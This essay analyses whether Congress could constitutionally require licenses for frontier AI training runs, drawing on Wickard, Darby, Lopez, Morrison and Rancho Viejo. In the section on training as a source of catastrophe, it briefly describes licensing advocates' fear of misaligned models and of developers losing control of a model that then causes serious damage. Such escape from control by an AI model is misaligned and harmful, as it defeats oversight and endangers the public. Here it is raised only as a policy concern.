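# Constitutional authority for a federal licensing regime for frontier model training

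## Licensing a training run and the constitutional questions it raises

A federal licensing regime for frontier model training would make it illegal to carry out a very large AI training run in the United States without the government's permission. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of summer 2026, Congress had passed no such law, and it is unsettled whether the Constitution would allow one. The first question is whether Congress's power over interstate commerce covers training a model, even one that never leaves the company that trained it. If it does, the second question is whether the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would still forbid the license requirement. The third is how far a federal agency could go toward licensing without a statute that clearly authorizes it.

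### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer starts with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, have largely arbitrary values. Software repeatedly feeds the network data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The result is a file of weights that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer can publish that file, sell access to the model, or keep the model to itself.

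A government that wants to license only the largest training runs has to identify them before there is a model to test. The usual method is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that these thresholds are popular because capability tends to rise with training compute, regulators can measure and verify the figure, and developers can estimate it before a run begins. A license to train depends heavily on that advance estimate.

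The most common threshold in American proposals is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used it to decide who had to report to the government. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold, but its final version covered only runs that also cost more than $100 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities".

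Compute is only a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same capability from a run that falls below the compute threshold. If Congress writes the threshold into a statute, only Congress can change it. An agency could update it faster, but opponents have more legal grounds to challenge an agency's definition than a statutory one. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes a common compromise, in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency adds and updates the technical details.

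One example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A company owns a data center in a single state. It trains a model there with more than 10^26 operations and uses the model only for its own research. It sells no access, publishes no weights and gives no outsider a copy. Suppose the data center holds 100,000 chips and each sustains 4 x 10^14 operations a second, averaged over the whole run. Then:

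- 100,000 x (4 x 10^14) = 4 x 10^19 operations a second for the whole cluster
- 10^26 / (4 x 10^19) = 2.5 x 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster would cross the European threshold on its third day. A company with a tenth of the chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26. The 10^26 threshold would still apply, because it measures total computation regardless of speed.

### What kind of permission

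*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, describes three points at which a government could require approval: training, the release of model weights, and access through an API, which lets customers query a model without holding its weights. A license to train applies at the first point, and a license to release applies at the other two. Nuclear law similarly requires a company to get one permission to build a reactor and another to run it.

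The company in the example would never need a license to release, however capable its model turned out to be, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone. A license to train would require it to get permission before the first of its 29 days. People who think the danger begins while the model is still inside the company, through theft of the weights or loss of control over the model, will want a license to train. But that license is harder to connect to commerce, since the company is offering nothing to anybody.

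A reporting requirement is less demanding than a license. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum also from the Institute for Law & AI, treats tracking the creation of models separately from licensing it. Executive Order 14110, for example, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most capable models or intended to. The reports had to cover their training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Once a company had filed its reports, it could proceed without waiting for approval.

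With an emergency stop order, by contrast, training can begin without permission, and the government may halt it if it finds that the danger is sufficient. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would give the Commerce Secretary this power. If officials do nothing, the training run continues, whereas under a licensing requirement it could not start.

### Congress's listed powers

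A federal law must rest on at least one of the powers the Constitution lists for Congress. States, by contrast, have a general authority to govern, called the police power. California could therefore require a license to train a frontier model without pointing to a specific power that authorizes it, as long as the Constitution did not prohibit the requirement.

Chief Justice John Roberts explained in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the challenge to the federal health insurance mandate, that prohibitions such as those in the Bill of Rights matter only once Congress has authority to act. A law that rests on none of Congress's listed powers fails, even if it violates nobody's rights. Congress could use its taxing power instead of its commerce power. Roberts noted that Congress may tax an activity it could not forbid, so a tax on large training runs would raise a different question from a ban on unlicensed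 ones.

The natural source of authority for licensing is the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court sorted what Congress may regulate under the interstate part of the clause into three categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Regulate Interstate Commerce* (2021), a short guide for legislators, gives examples of each.

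**Channels of interstate commerce** are the routes along which trade moves, such as highways, waterways, railroads, airspace and telecommunication networks. Congress may keep people from using them for harmful ends even when the harm has nothing to do with trade. A federal appeals court upheld the prosecution of a man who traveled the interstate highways to burn churches in four states. The company in the example may well download its training data over the internet, which is a channel, but the month of computation that follows happens inside one building.

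**Instrumentalities, persons and things in commerce.** Instrumentalities are the means of transport, such as aircraft and trains. Federal laws against destroying an aircraft, or stealing from a shipment on its way between states, fall into this category. Chips shipped from another state are things in commerce during the journey, but it is much less obvious that this lets Congress govern every later use of them.

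Congress may regulate local activity that, taken as a class, substantially affects interstate commerce. Courts aggregate the effects of everyone who engages in the activity, so one person's small share is no defense. On this basis, the Supreme Court has upheld federal rules on coal mining within a state and on loan sharks who extort money from local borrowers. Earlier cases were inconsistent about whether any effect was enough, until the Court held in *Lopez* that the effect must be substantial.

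Most of the dispute over in-house training falls under the substantial effects test, because the run itself is local and the case for federal power rests on its consequences elsewhere. Until 1937, the Court treated manufacturing and mining as coming before commerce and therefore belonging to the states. That rule would have given the company a simpler defense, because training a model looks much like manufacturing, but the Court has since abandoned it.

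### Means and ends

The list of powers ends with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress make laws for "carrying into Execution" its other powers. Courts read the clause broadly. In *United States v. Comstock* (2010), the Supreme Court asked whether a federal law was a means "rationally related" to carrying out a listed power. The law let the government hold mentally ill, sexually dangerous federal prisoners after their sentences ended, which no listed power expressly authorizes.

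The Court reasoned that Congress may create crimes to enforce its listed powers, although the Constitution mentions only a handful of crimes, and may then build prisons for the people it convicts. As their custodian, the government may protect the public from the danger they pose. The Court rejected the challengers' argument that Congress could go no more than one step beyond a listed power. It also stressed that the law was a modest addition to a long-standing system and covered only people already in federal custody, so the decision leaves room to argue about broader laws.

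In his separate opinion in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a case about homegrown marijuana, Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that activities that merely affect interstate commerce are not part of it, so the power to regulate them must come partly from the Necessary and Proper Clause. In his view, Congress may even regulate local conduct that does not itself substantially affect interstate commerce, if leaving it alone would undercut a wider regulation of an interstate market. Applied to AI, this argument would defend a rule on in-house training runs as a way to make a law on commercially sold models effective. Its strength would depend on whether regulating sold models required regulating in-house runs too.

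The standard of review also helps the government. Under rational-basis review, a court asks only whether Congress could rationally have concluded that an activity substantially affects commerce, a task that the majority in *Raich* called "a modest one". A judge could therefore uphold a licensing requirement for training while doubting the economics behind it. But *Lopez* quotes Justice Hugo Black's remark that the sufficiency of the effect is "ultimately a judicial rather than a legislative question".

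### Speech and prior restraint

Even if Congress has the power to license training runs, a challenger can still invoke the First Amendment, and a court may then apply a stricter standard than rational-basis review. The court first has to decide whether the law burdens speech at all. A rule about the strength of a bridge does not, even though engineers express ideas in their designs, but it is contested whether a rule about training a model does.

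When a law burdens speech, the level of scrutiny usually depends on whether the law targets content. If it does, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it often loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that affect speech without singling out a subject or viewpoint. These laws need only serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of what a model will write, which points toward intermediate scrutiny if speech is involved. An official who refused a license because of the opinions a model might express would invite strict scrutiny.

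A license requires permission in advance, so any licensing scheme that covers speech is also subject to the law on prior restraints. A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before it occurs, and the standard example is a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Courts distrust such rules more than punishment after the fact because the public never sees what the censor held back, and because an official can suppress a work simply by failing to decide.

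Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, distinguish two forms of prior restraint. They call government classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They consider approval of models before release an administrative prior restraint, meaning a general permit procedure, and predict that courts would allow it if the procedure had proper safeguards.

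If a company would use a model only in-house, someone challenging a training license has to explain what speech the government has stopped, since nobody outside the company would ever have seen the model or its output. By contrast, a release license stops a company from giving a model to the public, which at least resembles publishing. The challenger could answer that research is itself protected and that the company needs the model to do it.

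### Limits on Congress and limits on agencies

The commerce power and the First Amendment limit what Congress can enact. An agency faces the same limits, and it also has only the authority that a statute gives it. A court could therefore strike down a constitutional rule from the Commerce Department because Congress never authorized the department to make it.

If a court finds that an agency lacked authority, Congress can grant it by statute. But a new statute based on the commerce power will not overcome a ruling that this power does not reach in-house training, no matter which agency administers the statute.

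Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance, and control over who may train frontier models would probably qualify. The nondelegation doctrine limits the statute itself by forbidding Congress to hand over lawmaking power without a principle to guide its use. A one-line law requiring an agency to license "dangerous AI" would therefore be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

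*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines whether current statutes could authorize a licensing system. It covers the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and many less likely candidates, deliberately including some far-fetched ones. Several could support part of such a system, but the memorandum concludes that they could not support all of it. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that Congress would have to legislate.

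### Why licensing became a live issue in 2026

Events in 2026 turned this from an academic question into a practical one. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a leap in hacking ability. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export rules against Anthropic's models. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

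The administration's two steps in June concerned the release of finished models, and neither required a company to ask permission before starting a training run. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". By then California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws, each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for federal legislation, and the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to take up the subject. *Constitutional Collision*, a commentary by the law firm MBHB, reports that the White House's legislative framework describes AI development as an "inherently interstate phenomenon". That wording supports a claim of federal power over training, though it does not bind a court.

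## Wickard v. Filburn: wheat grown for a farmer's own use

*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) is the main Supreme Court precedent for applying the commerce power to something a producer keeps. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew more wheat than a federal quota allowed. The Court held that Congress could penalize the excess even if he fed all of it to his own animals and family. The company in the running example is similar because it also makes something valuable and uses it on the premises.

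### The quota and Filburn's crop

Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938, the Secretary of Agriculture set a national acreage for wheat each year, and officials divided it among states, counties and individual farms. If the wheat supply was expected to exceed a normal year's domestic consumption and exports by more than 35 percent, a compulsory marketing quota took effect. Farmers could block the quota in a referendum if more than a third of voters opposed it. In May 1941, 81 percent voted in favor.

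The program was meant to keep the price of wheat up. The United States had exported more than 25 percent of its wheat in the 1920s but averaged less than 10 percent in the decade ending in 1940, and the surplus filled grain elevators and tied up railroad cars. In 1941, farmers who cooperated with the program received about $1.16 a bushel, while the world price was 40 cents.

Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm. His allotment for the 1941 crop was 11.1 acres, and he sowed 23. The 11.9 extra acres produced 239 bushels, on which he owed a penalty of 49 cents each:

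- 239 x $0.49 = $117.11

He could have avoided paying by storing the excess under federal rules or handing it over to the Secretary. He sued instead.

Filburn usually sold part of his wheat crop, fed part to livestock (some of which he also sold), ground some into flour and kept the rest for seed. Modern accounts tend to simplify this. *From weed to whiskey* (2026), a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the wheat at issue as extra wheat for the family's personal use. Nobody had told the Court what Filburn meant to do with the 1941 harvest, but the statute's penalty applied whether or not he sold any of it. The Court therefore had to decide whether Congress could regulate wheat that would never be for sale.

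### Darby and production for sale

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had settled an easier question in *U.S. v. Darby* (1941). A Georgia lumber manufacturer faced charges of paying less than the federal minimum wage, then 25 cents an hour, and shipping the lumber to other states. The trial court threw out the indictment on the old ground that manufacturing is not interstate commerce.

The Supreme Court agreed that manufacturing is not itself interstate commerce but still reversed. It held that Congress could bar goods from interstate shipment if it disapproved of how employers had produced them. This required the Court to overrule *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, a 1918 decision that had struck down a ban on interstate shipment of goods made with child labor. Congress could also regulate wages inside the mill as a reasonable means of keeping such goods out of commerce. The manufacturer's small size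 was no defense, because "competition by a small part may affect the whole".

*Darby* largely supports licensing a company that trains a model to sell access nationwide, because the training run is production for commerce. Congress could forbid the sale of models trained without a license and enforce that rule at the data center. The Supreme Court also read the wage law to cover goods that a manufacturer expects to ship when making them, even if some never leave the state. By that reasoning, a company that trained a model for sale and later decided to keep it would still have been producing for commerce. But the company in the running example never planned to sell, so the government would need to rely on *Wickard*.

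### How home-grown wheat affects a national price

Filburn argued that growing and eating wheat are local activities whose effects on interstate commerce are at most "indirect". The Supreme Court admitted that none of its decisions had allowed Congress to regulate production when no part of the product was intended for interstate commerce. But it refused to decide the case by labels such as "production" and "indirect". It held that Congress could regulate a local activity, even one not regarded as commerce, if the activity had "a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce".

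To find that effect, the Court started from the settled point that Congress may regulate the price of goods in interstate commerce. The quota regulated the price of wheat by limiting how much could affect the market. Farmers' use of their own wheat mattered because it was the part of consumption that varied most. It varied by more than 20 percent of average production, while the amounts people ate and farmers saved for seed were fairly steady.

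The Court described two ways in which this wheat could push the price down. First, threshed wheat is ready to sell, so it "overhangs the market." If the price rises, farmers are tempted to sell, and the new supply stops the rise. Second, even if a farmer never sells the wheat, it meets a need that he would otherwise have met by buying some. In the Court's words, "Home-grown wheat in this sense competes with wheat in commerce."

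Filburn's 239 bushels did not move the national price, but the Court considered the aggregate effect of farmers like him. Even if his own contribution was trivial, it was not trivial when "taken together with that of many others similarly situated". If Congress could not regulate such farmers, then by growing wheat for themselves they could defeat its effort to raise the price.

### Applying the reasoning to an in-house run

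The substitution argument seems at first to apply easily to model training. A company that trains its own research model does not have to buy access to someone else's. If it would otherwise have done so, training in-house removes a sale from the interstate market, as Filburn's use of his own wheat did.

The argument that the product may enter the market is, if anything, stronger for AI than for wheat. A farmer gives up the wheat he sells, but a company can sell access to its model while still using it, and can start selling without producing anything new. A regulator therefore can't infer much from a company's promise of internal use about whether the model will be on the market next year.

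A training license would apply at an earlier stage than the penalty in *Wickard*, though. Filburn owed the penalty only once he threshed the wheat. If he had cut the excess and fed it to his animals as hay, he would have owed nothing, because it would not have become part of the grain overhanging the market. The nearest equivalent to threshing in AI is the end of the training run, when a usable set of weights exists, but a developer would need the license before the run begins. The government could reply that acreage allotments also influenced what farmers planted, and that *Darby* let Congress stop "the initial step toward transportation". But the manufacturer in *Darby* intended to ship the goods.

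Filburn faced a charge per bushel and an unlicensed developer would face a ban, but that difference probably matters less because *Darby* treats prohibition as one form of regulation. A footnote in *Wickard* on foreign wheat programs mentions that Australia licensed its growers and forbade them to sow more than their licenses allowed.

Aggregation helps the government much less here than it did in 1942, when a great many farmers were in Filburn's position. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and those that never sell access might number one or two, or none. Adding up the effects of so few companies does not turn a trivial effect on interstate commerce into a substantial one.

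The government may not need aggregation, because a frontier run is so large. A company that spends more than $100 million on one, the cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, might otherwise have been a very large customer of another developer, so its decision to train its own model could affect the market by itself. But the government would then have to show the effects of particular runs, without relying on the combined effects of a large class.

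It could try to avoid that by defining the class as all frontier training, both in-house and commercial, whose combined effect on commerce is plainly substantial. Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, object to this kind of move in a dispute over home distilling. They argue that if the government may choose a broad enough class, the choice largely decides the case before a court has looked at any effects. In *Wickard*, the Court looked specifically at wheat that farmers consumed where they grew it.

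A compute threshold would not in itself be an obstacle. The wheat program exempted farms with no more than 15 acres of wheat, so Congress can exempt small producers and still regulate larger ones.

Fungibility is a more serious problem. Bushels of the same kind of wheat are nearly interchangeable, so a bushel that Filburn grew could replace one he would have bought. Models differ in what they can do. A company that could pay for access to an equivalent model would have little reason to train one at enormous cost. A company that trains its own may well do so because nobody sells what it needs, in which case the training run doesn't replace a purchase. The substitution argument is therefore weakest for a model well ahead of anything on the market, which is also the kind that would be the main target of a licensing law.

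The government could answer that the company would have bought the next-best model instead. The government's better argument is probably that the company could start selling its own model at any time. A uniquely capable model would disturb the market far more than another few hundred bushels of wheat.

The purpose of the law also matters. The wheat program was meant to raise the price of wheat, and home-grown wheat lowered it. A licensing law would be meant to prevent disasters such as the theft of dangerous model weights, and an in-house training run might reduce demand for commercial models without undermining that aim. The Supreme Court said in *Darby* that Congress's motives are not for courts to review, but it was discussing a rule about interstate shipment, which is commerce on any definition. Congress would have a stronger case if its statute also regulated the sale of models, because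 the government could then use Justice Scalia's argument from *Gonzales v. Raich*.

### The originalist objection

Originalists hold that the Constitution's words keep the meaning they had for the public when it was adopted. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued for three decades that "commerce" then meant trade, and that the Court has let Congress regulate far beyond that meaning. He repeated the point in 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about a federal pesticide law. The New Republic's *Clarence Thomas Dreams of Monarchy* reports that he wrote that the commerce power covers "selling, buying, and bartering" across state lines but not agriculture or manufacturing.

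The historical evidence comes largely from Randy Barnett, a law professor at Georgetown. Barnett (2026), in *Brief of Professor Randy E. Barnett as Amicus Curiae*, cites dictionaries of the period that define commerce as exchange, trade or "traffick". He also cites a proposal at the Constitutional Convention to promote "agriculture, commerce, trades and manufactures", a list that would make little sense if commerce already included the rest. On this reading, a training run is manufacturing rather than commerce. Congress could still require a license to sell model access across state lines, but a license requirement for training would be hard to defend, even for a company that planned to sell access to the model.

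The dictionaries do not settle whether *Darby* and *Wickard* were right, however, because both decisions let Congress regulate local activity as a means of regulating commerce. In *Darby*, the Court accepted that manufacturing is not commerce, and *Wickard* did not depend on calling Filburn's farming commerce. Barnett agrees that the Necessary and Proper Clause allows some regulation of this kind, but he wants judges to insist that a rule on local conduct is genuinely necessary for regulating interstate trade. He finds support in *Landor* (2026), a spending power case, which he reads as requiring a link to the constitutional power itself and not merely to a statute's goals.

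Shapiro and Burrus argue that a purchase that never happened is not interstate commerce. If substitution were enough, they say, Congress could regulate growing vegetables, repairing one's own house or teaching one's children at home, because families who do these things also buy less. They think *Wickard* was wrong but would let it stand on its facts, because Filburn ran a commercial farm and the two sides had agreed on a detailed record of how the wheat market worked.

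That compromise would protect a household more than it would protect an AI company. Barnett would define economic activity as activity undertaken for gain, and a company that trains a model for its own research is normally trying to make money. The government would still have to prove its case with evidence about the market for models, as it did with wheat, and the fungibility problem would make that hard.

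Defenders of the modern doctrine rely mainly on precedent and consequences. Chemerinsky (2026), the dean of Berkeley's law school, writes in *The radicalism of Clarence Thomas* that the Court has rejected Thomas's view without exception since 1937. He warns that adopting it would make every federal environmental statute unconstitutional, along with most federal criminal laws and the regulation of subjects from broadcasting to product safety. This is a strong reason for judges to hesitate, though it does not show that Thomas is wrong about the eighteenth century. For historical support, the *Wickard* opinion cited Chief Justice John Marshall, who in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) described the commerce power very broadly and expected politics, more than courts, to restrain it. But Barnett quotes a statement in *Gibbons* that the "completely internal commerce" of a state is reserved to that state.

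### Whether Wickard is still binding

*Wickard* is still binding because the Supreme Court has never overruled it and lower courts cannot. Reason's *Clarence Thomas explains why the Commerce Clause cannot justify federal bans* (2026), which sides with Thomas, concedes that he has won little support from his colleagues.

Recent challenges have mostly targeted *Gonzales v. Raich*, which extended *Wickard* to homegrown marijuana. In July 2026, John Ream, an Ohio brewer who wants to distill whiskey at home, petitioned the Supreme Court to overrule or narrow *Raich*. On October 19, the Court agreed to hear a different home-distilling case (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*). The question in that case concerns the taxing power, so the Court can decide it without reconsidering *Wickard*.

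## Lopez and Morrison: where the commerce power stops

For more than fifty years after *Wickard*, the Supreme Court struck down no federal rule on private conduct as beyond the commerce power. *Lopez* ended that run in 1995, and the same five justices struck down a second law in *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Both laws dealt with violence, and the government defended both by arguing that violence damages the national economy. Anyone who would license training runs only because frontier models are dangerous has to make a similar argument.

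### A handgun in a San Antonio school

In March 1992 Alfonso Lopez, a twelfth-grader, carried a concealed .38 caliber handgun and five bullets into Edison High School in San Antonio. School officials confronted him after an anonymous tip, and he admitted having the gun. Texas charged him first, but the next day federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a crime to knowingly possess a gun on school grounds or within 1,000 feet of them. A trial judge sentenced him to six months in prison. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that ruling by five votes to four.

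The government offered two routes from the gun to interstate commerce:

- **Costs of crime.** Guns near schools lead to violent crime. Insurance spreads the cost across the whole population, and fear keeps people from traveling to places they think are unsafe.
- **National productivity.** Guns disrupt teaching. Students who learn less become less productive adults, and the economy suffers.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion objected that this reasoning had no stopping point, though it did not deny that such effects exist. If the cost of violent crime were enough to justify federal regulation, Congress could regulate all violent crime and anything that might lead to it. The argument from productivity would also let it regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, or write a curriculum for every local school. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, argued that Congress could rationally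 treat schools as commercial, since they teach skills that people use at work. Rehnquist answered that the same was true of raising children. To uphold the law, he wrote, the Court would have to "pile inference upon inference" and give Congress the general police power that belongs to the states.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote a narrower separate opinion in *Lopez*, and theirs were two of the five votes in the majority. Kennedy wrote that the decision did not call *Wickard* into question, and that Congress may regulate commercial activity on the assumption that the country has a single market. He objected to the gun law because neither the people it covered nor their conduct had a commercial character, and because it intruded on education, a traditional concern of the states. More than 40 states already had laws against guns at schools. A training license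 would mostly cover companies, in a field that the states have only just begun to regulate, so it should trouble a judge who shares Kennedy's view much less.

### Why findings did not save the law in Morrison

Congress made no findings about commerce when it passed the gun law. It added some in 1994, but the government did not rely on them to make up for the original omission. One could therefore read *Lopez* as a ruling about poor preparation, a problem that a more careful Congress could avoid.

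The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Morrison*. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, alleged that two football players had raped her. She sued them under a section of the Violence Against Women Act of 1994 that let victims of gender-motivated violence claim damages from their attackers. Before passing it, Congress had held four years of hearings and received reports from task forces in 21 states. One estimate in the record put the cost of domestic violence at $5 billion to $10 billion a year. The attorneys general of 38 states had urged Congress to act.

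Congress had concluded that gender-motivated violence deterred women from traveling and from working in interstate business, lowered productivity and raised medical costs. Rehnquist replied that these findings relied on reasoning the Court had rejected in *Lopez*. That reasoning followed a chain of causes from a violent crime to every distant effect on commerce. It would also let Congress regulate murder, since violent crime as a whole must cost more than gender-motivated violence alone. The majority objected to the type of effect, not its size, so better data would not have answered the objection.

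The majority in Morrison observed that the Court had never upheld a law by adding up the effects of noneconomic activity, but it did not adopt a flat rule against doing so.

Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Morrison*, thought the decision could not be reconciled with *Wickard*. He wrote that home-grown wheat mattered because it affected supply and demand, and that the deaths of 2,000 to 4,000 women a year at the hands of domestic abusers affected them too. Justice Stephen Breyer, also dissenting, asked why it should matter whether a cause is economic, if fumes from a factory and from a home fireplace do the same commercial damage in another state. His question applies to AI, because a stolen model would be just as dangerous whether a company or a charity had trained it. But the dissenters lost, and under the majority's approach it matters a great deal whether the activity causing the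 harm is economic.

### The four considerations

In *Morrison* the Court listed four considerations that had led it to strike down the gun law in *Lopez*, and lower courts have used them as a checklist. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Rancho Viejo, LLC v. Norton* (2003) is a useful comparison because the government won. A developer wanted to build 280 homes on 202 acres near San Diego. Federal officials objected under the Endangered Species Act because the work would harm the arroyo toad. The toads in that area never leave California.

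| | *Lopez* | *Morrison* | *Rancho Viejo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the regulated activity economic? | No: having a gun near a school | No: gender-motivated violence | Yes: building a commercial housing development |
| Does the statute have a jurisdictional element? | No | No | No |
| Did Congress make findings about the effect on commerce? | None when it passed the law | Extensive | None about housing construction |
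| How close is the link to interstate commerce? | Remote | Remote | Close |
| Result | Struck down | Struck down | Upheld |

A jurisdictional element is wording that limits a law to conduct with a stated link to interstate commerce. The Endangered Species Act had no such wording, and Congress had made no findings on the point that decided the case. The government still won, mainly because the regulated activity was economic. That also made the link to commerce easier to prove, since the court presumed that the project would draw materials, workers and buyers from other states.

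### Training as a costly industrial activity

On this approach a frontier training run looks much more like the housing project than the gun. The company in the running example fills a building with 100,000 chips, hires engineers and buys power, all in the hope of profit. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the 29-day run uses about 70,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what 80,000 American homes use in that time. *Lopez* itself approved earlier decisions that let Congress regulate restaurants because they used substantial supplies from other states.

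A training run differs from the gun possession in Lopez because it is a business operation, and because even one run buys enough chips and electricity to affect the markets for them. The mere fact of a purchase would not be enough, since somebody presumably bought Lopez's handgun too. A court could find this effect on commerce without assuming anything about what the model later does.

When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Rancho Viejo*, Chief Justice Roberts, then a judge on that court, dissented. He thought the panel had asked whether the regulation affected commerce, when it should have asked whether the regulated activity did. The statute prohibited harming a "hapless toad", and the housing development was merely how the harm came about. If such circumstances counted, Roberts wrote, the gun law in *Lopez* would have survived, because some student might bring a gun to school to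 sell it. He did not say that protecting the toad was unconstitutional, and he suggested looking for other grounds to uphold the protection.

A training license largely avoids this objection if the statute regulates the training run itself. A ban on unlicensed runs above 10^26 operations does this, because a run is an industrial process. A statute that forbade anyone to "create a catastrophic risk" would be closer to the rule about toads, because it would regulate the harm and treat the data center only as the place where the harm arises.

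Congress could strengthen its position with a jurisdictional element. After *Lopez*, Congress passed the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1996, which limits the ban to guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it. A licensing law could likewise cover runs on chips that have crossed a state or national border, which would include practically every frontier run. *Morrison* treats such wording as support for a law but does not hold that it is always enough. Breyer complained that such wording lets Congress regulate almost anything with a little redrafting.

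Congressional findings would help if they addressed interstate commerce. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand what frontier models are capable of. That expertise would help Congress document the danger. To justify using the commerce power, Congress would also want evidence on what developers spend, where their chips and power come from, and how in-house models affect the market for models on sale. In a passage MBHB quotes, the framework describes AI development as "interstate" and says it has "key foreign policy and national security implications". Repeating that description in a statute would give a judge a conclusion without supporting facts.

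### Training as a source of catastrophe

Supporters of licensing are mostly not worried about the price of chips. Mark and Scher describe government approval as a way to control AI development before anyone has built a superintelligent system. They fear two kinds of catastrophe: a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and misuse by rogue actors. Suppose the government defended a license on this basis alone. Its argument would run roughly as follows:

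1. A training run produces a model with dangerous abilities.
2. Somebody steals the weights, or the developer loses control of the model.
3. An attacker uses the model to make a weapon, or the model itself causes serious damage.
4. The disaster kills people and disrupts trade across the country.

The link to commerce comes only at the last step of the argument, and each earlier step depends on another failure or choice. The government reasoned the same way in *Lopez*, arguing that gun possession might lead to violence and that violence has economic costs. Both arguments also make it hard to limit Congress's power. If Congress may regulate whatever could contribute to a disaster that would hurt the economy, it may regulate much of biology and chemistry, and perhaps the teaching of both.

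A compute threshold limits the statute, but the Court was asking for a limit on the reasoning that justifies it. The Violence Against Women Act barred courts from using its new remedy to decide divorce or custody claims. The majority in *Morrison* gave that restriction little weight because the limits on Congress are not "solely a matter of legislative grace". A later Congress could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^20 operations and defend the change with the same argument about catastrophic risk.

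The government would still have some good answers. The violence in *Morrison* consisted of many separate local crimes, and the Court called suppressing such crime the best example of a power the Constitution leaves to the states. An epidemic or the collapse of a power grid would be a single event that crossed state lines, and no state could deal with it alone. *Lopez* also confirms that Congress may protect the instrumentalities of commerce even when "the threat may come only from intrastate activities". Congress could rely on that power to require a license meant to stop models from being used against railroads or air traffic control. But the government would still have to defend the causal steps between training a model and such an attack. The Court has never decided how probable or how large a disaster must be to justify regulation at that earlier stage.

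A safer reply is that the regulated activity must be economic, but the harm Congress fears need not be. The Court upheld the ban on racial discrimination in hotels, although Congress was attacking a moral wrong, because running a hotel for interstate guests is commerce. It also upheld a federal law that regulated surface coal mining largely because of the damage to land and water. Congress could likewise pass a licensing law because of the danger from frontier models and base its power to do so on the industrial character of training. This argument is probably enough to cover a commercial developer, including one that keeps its model in-house. But it makes the result depend on who is training and how, which Breyer found arbitrary.

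### A noncommercial run at a university

The hardest case for that reply would be a state university that trains a model above the threshold on donated chips to study how large networks learn. It publishes papers about the results, never releases the weights and charges nobody. The model would be as dangerous as a company's, but both of Kennedy's concerns would count against the government, because the university is not a commercial actor and education is a traditional responsibility of the states. The majority in *Lopez* also refused to call schools commercial, warning that any activity can look commercial if described generally enough.

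The government's best precedent is *National Association of Home Builders v. Babbitt*, which *Rancho Viejo* followed. A California county was planning a hospital and a power plant on land where an endangered fly lived. The D.C. Circuit called that construction "plainly an economic enterprise", even though a public body was behind it. By that standard, a university that runs 100,000 chips for a month is also engaged in economic activity, even if the chips were donated, because it still needs electricity and the donor could have sold or rented out the chips.

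The university would reply that a hospital and a power plant provide services that people pay for, while its model provides none. Telescopes and particle accelerators are also expensive, but few people would call the research done with them commerce. The Court did not say in *Lopez* or *Morrison* whether cost alone can make a noncommercial project economic.

The university could probably seek only an exemption for itself, based on its own facts. As Roberts noted in his dissent, a challenger seeking to strike down a whole statute must show that it has no valid applications. The challengers in Lopez and Morrison could do so because the laws at issue did not regulate economic activity, but a training license would clearly be valid for companies that sell access to their models.

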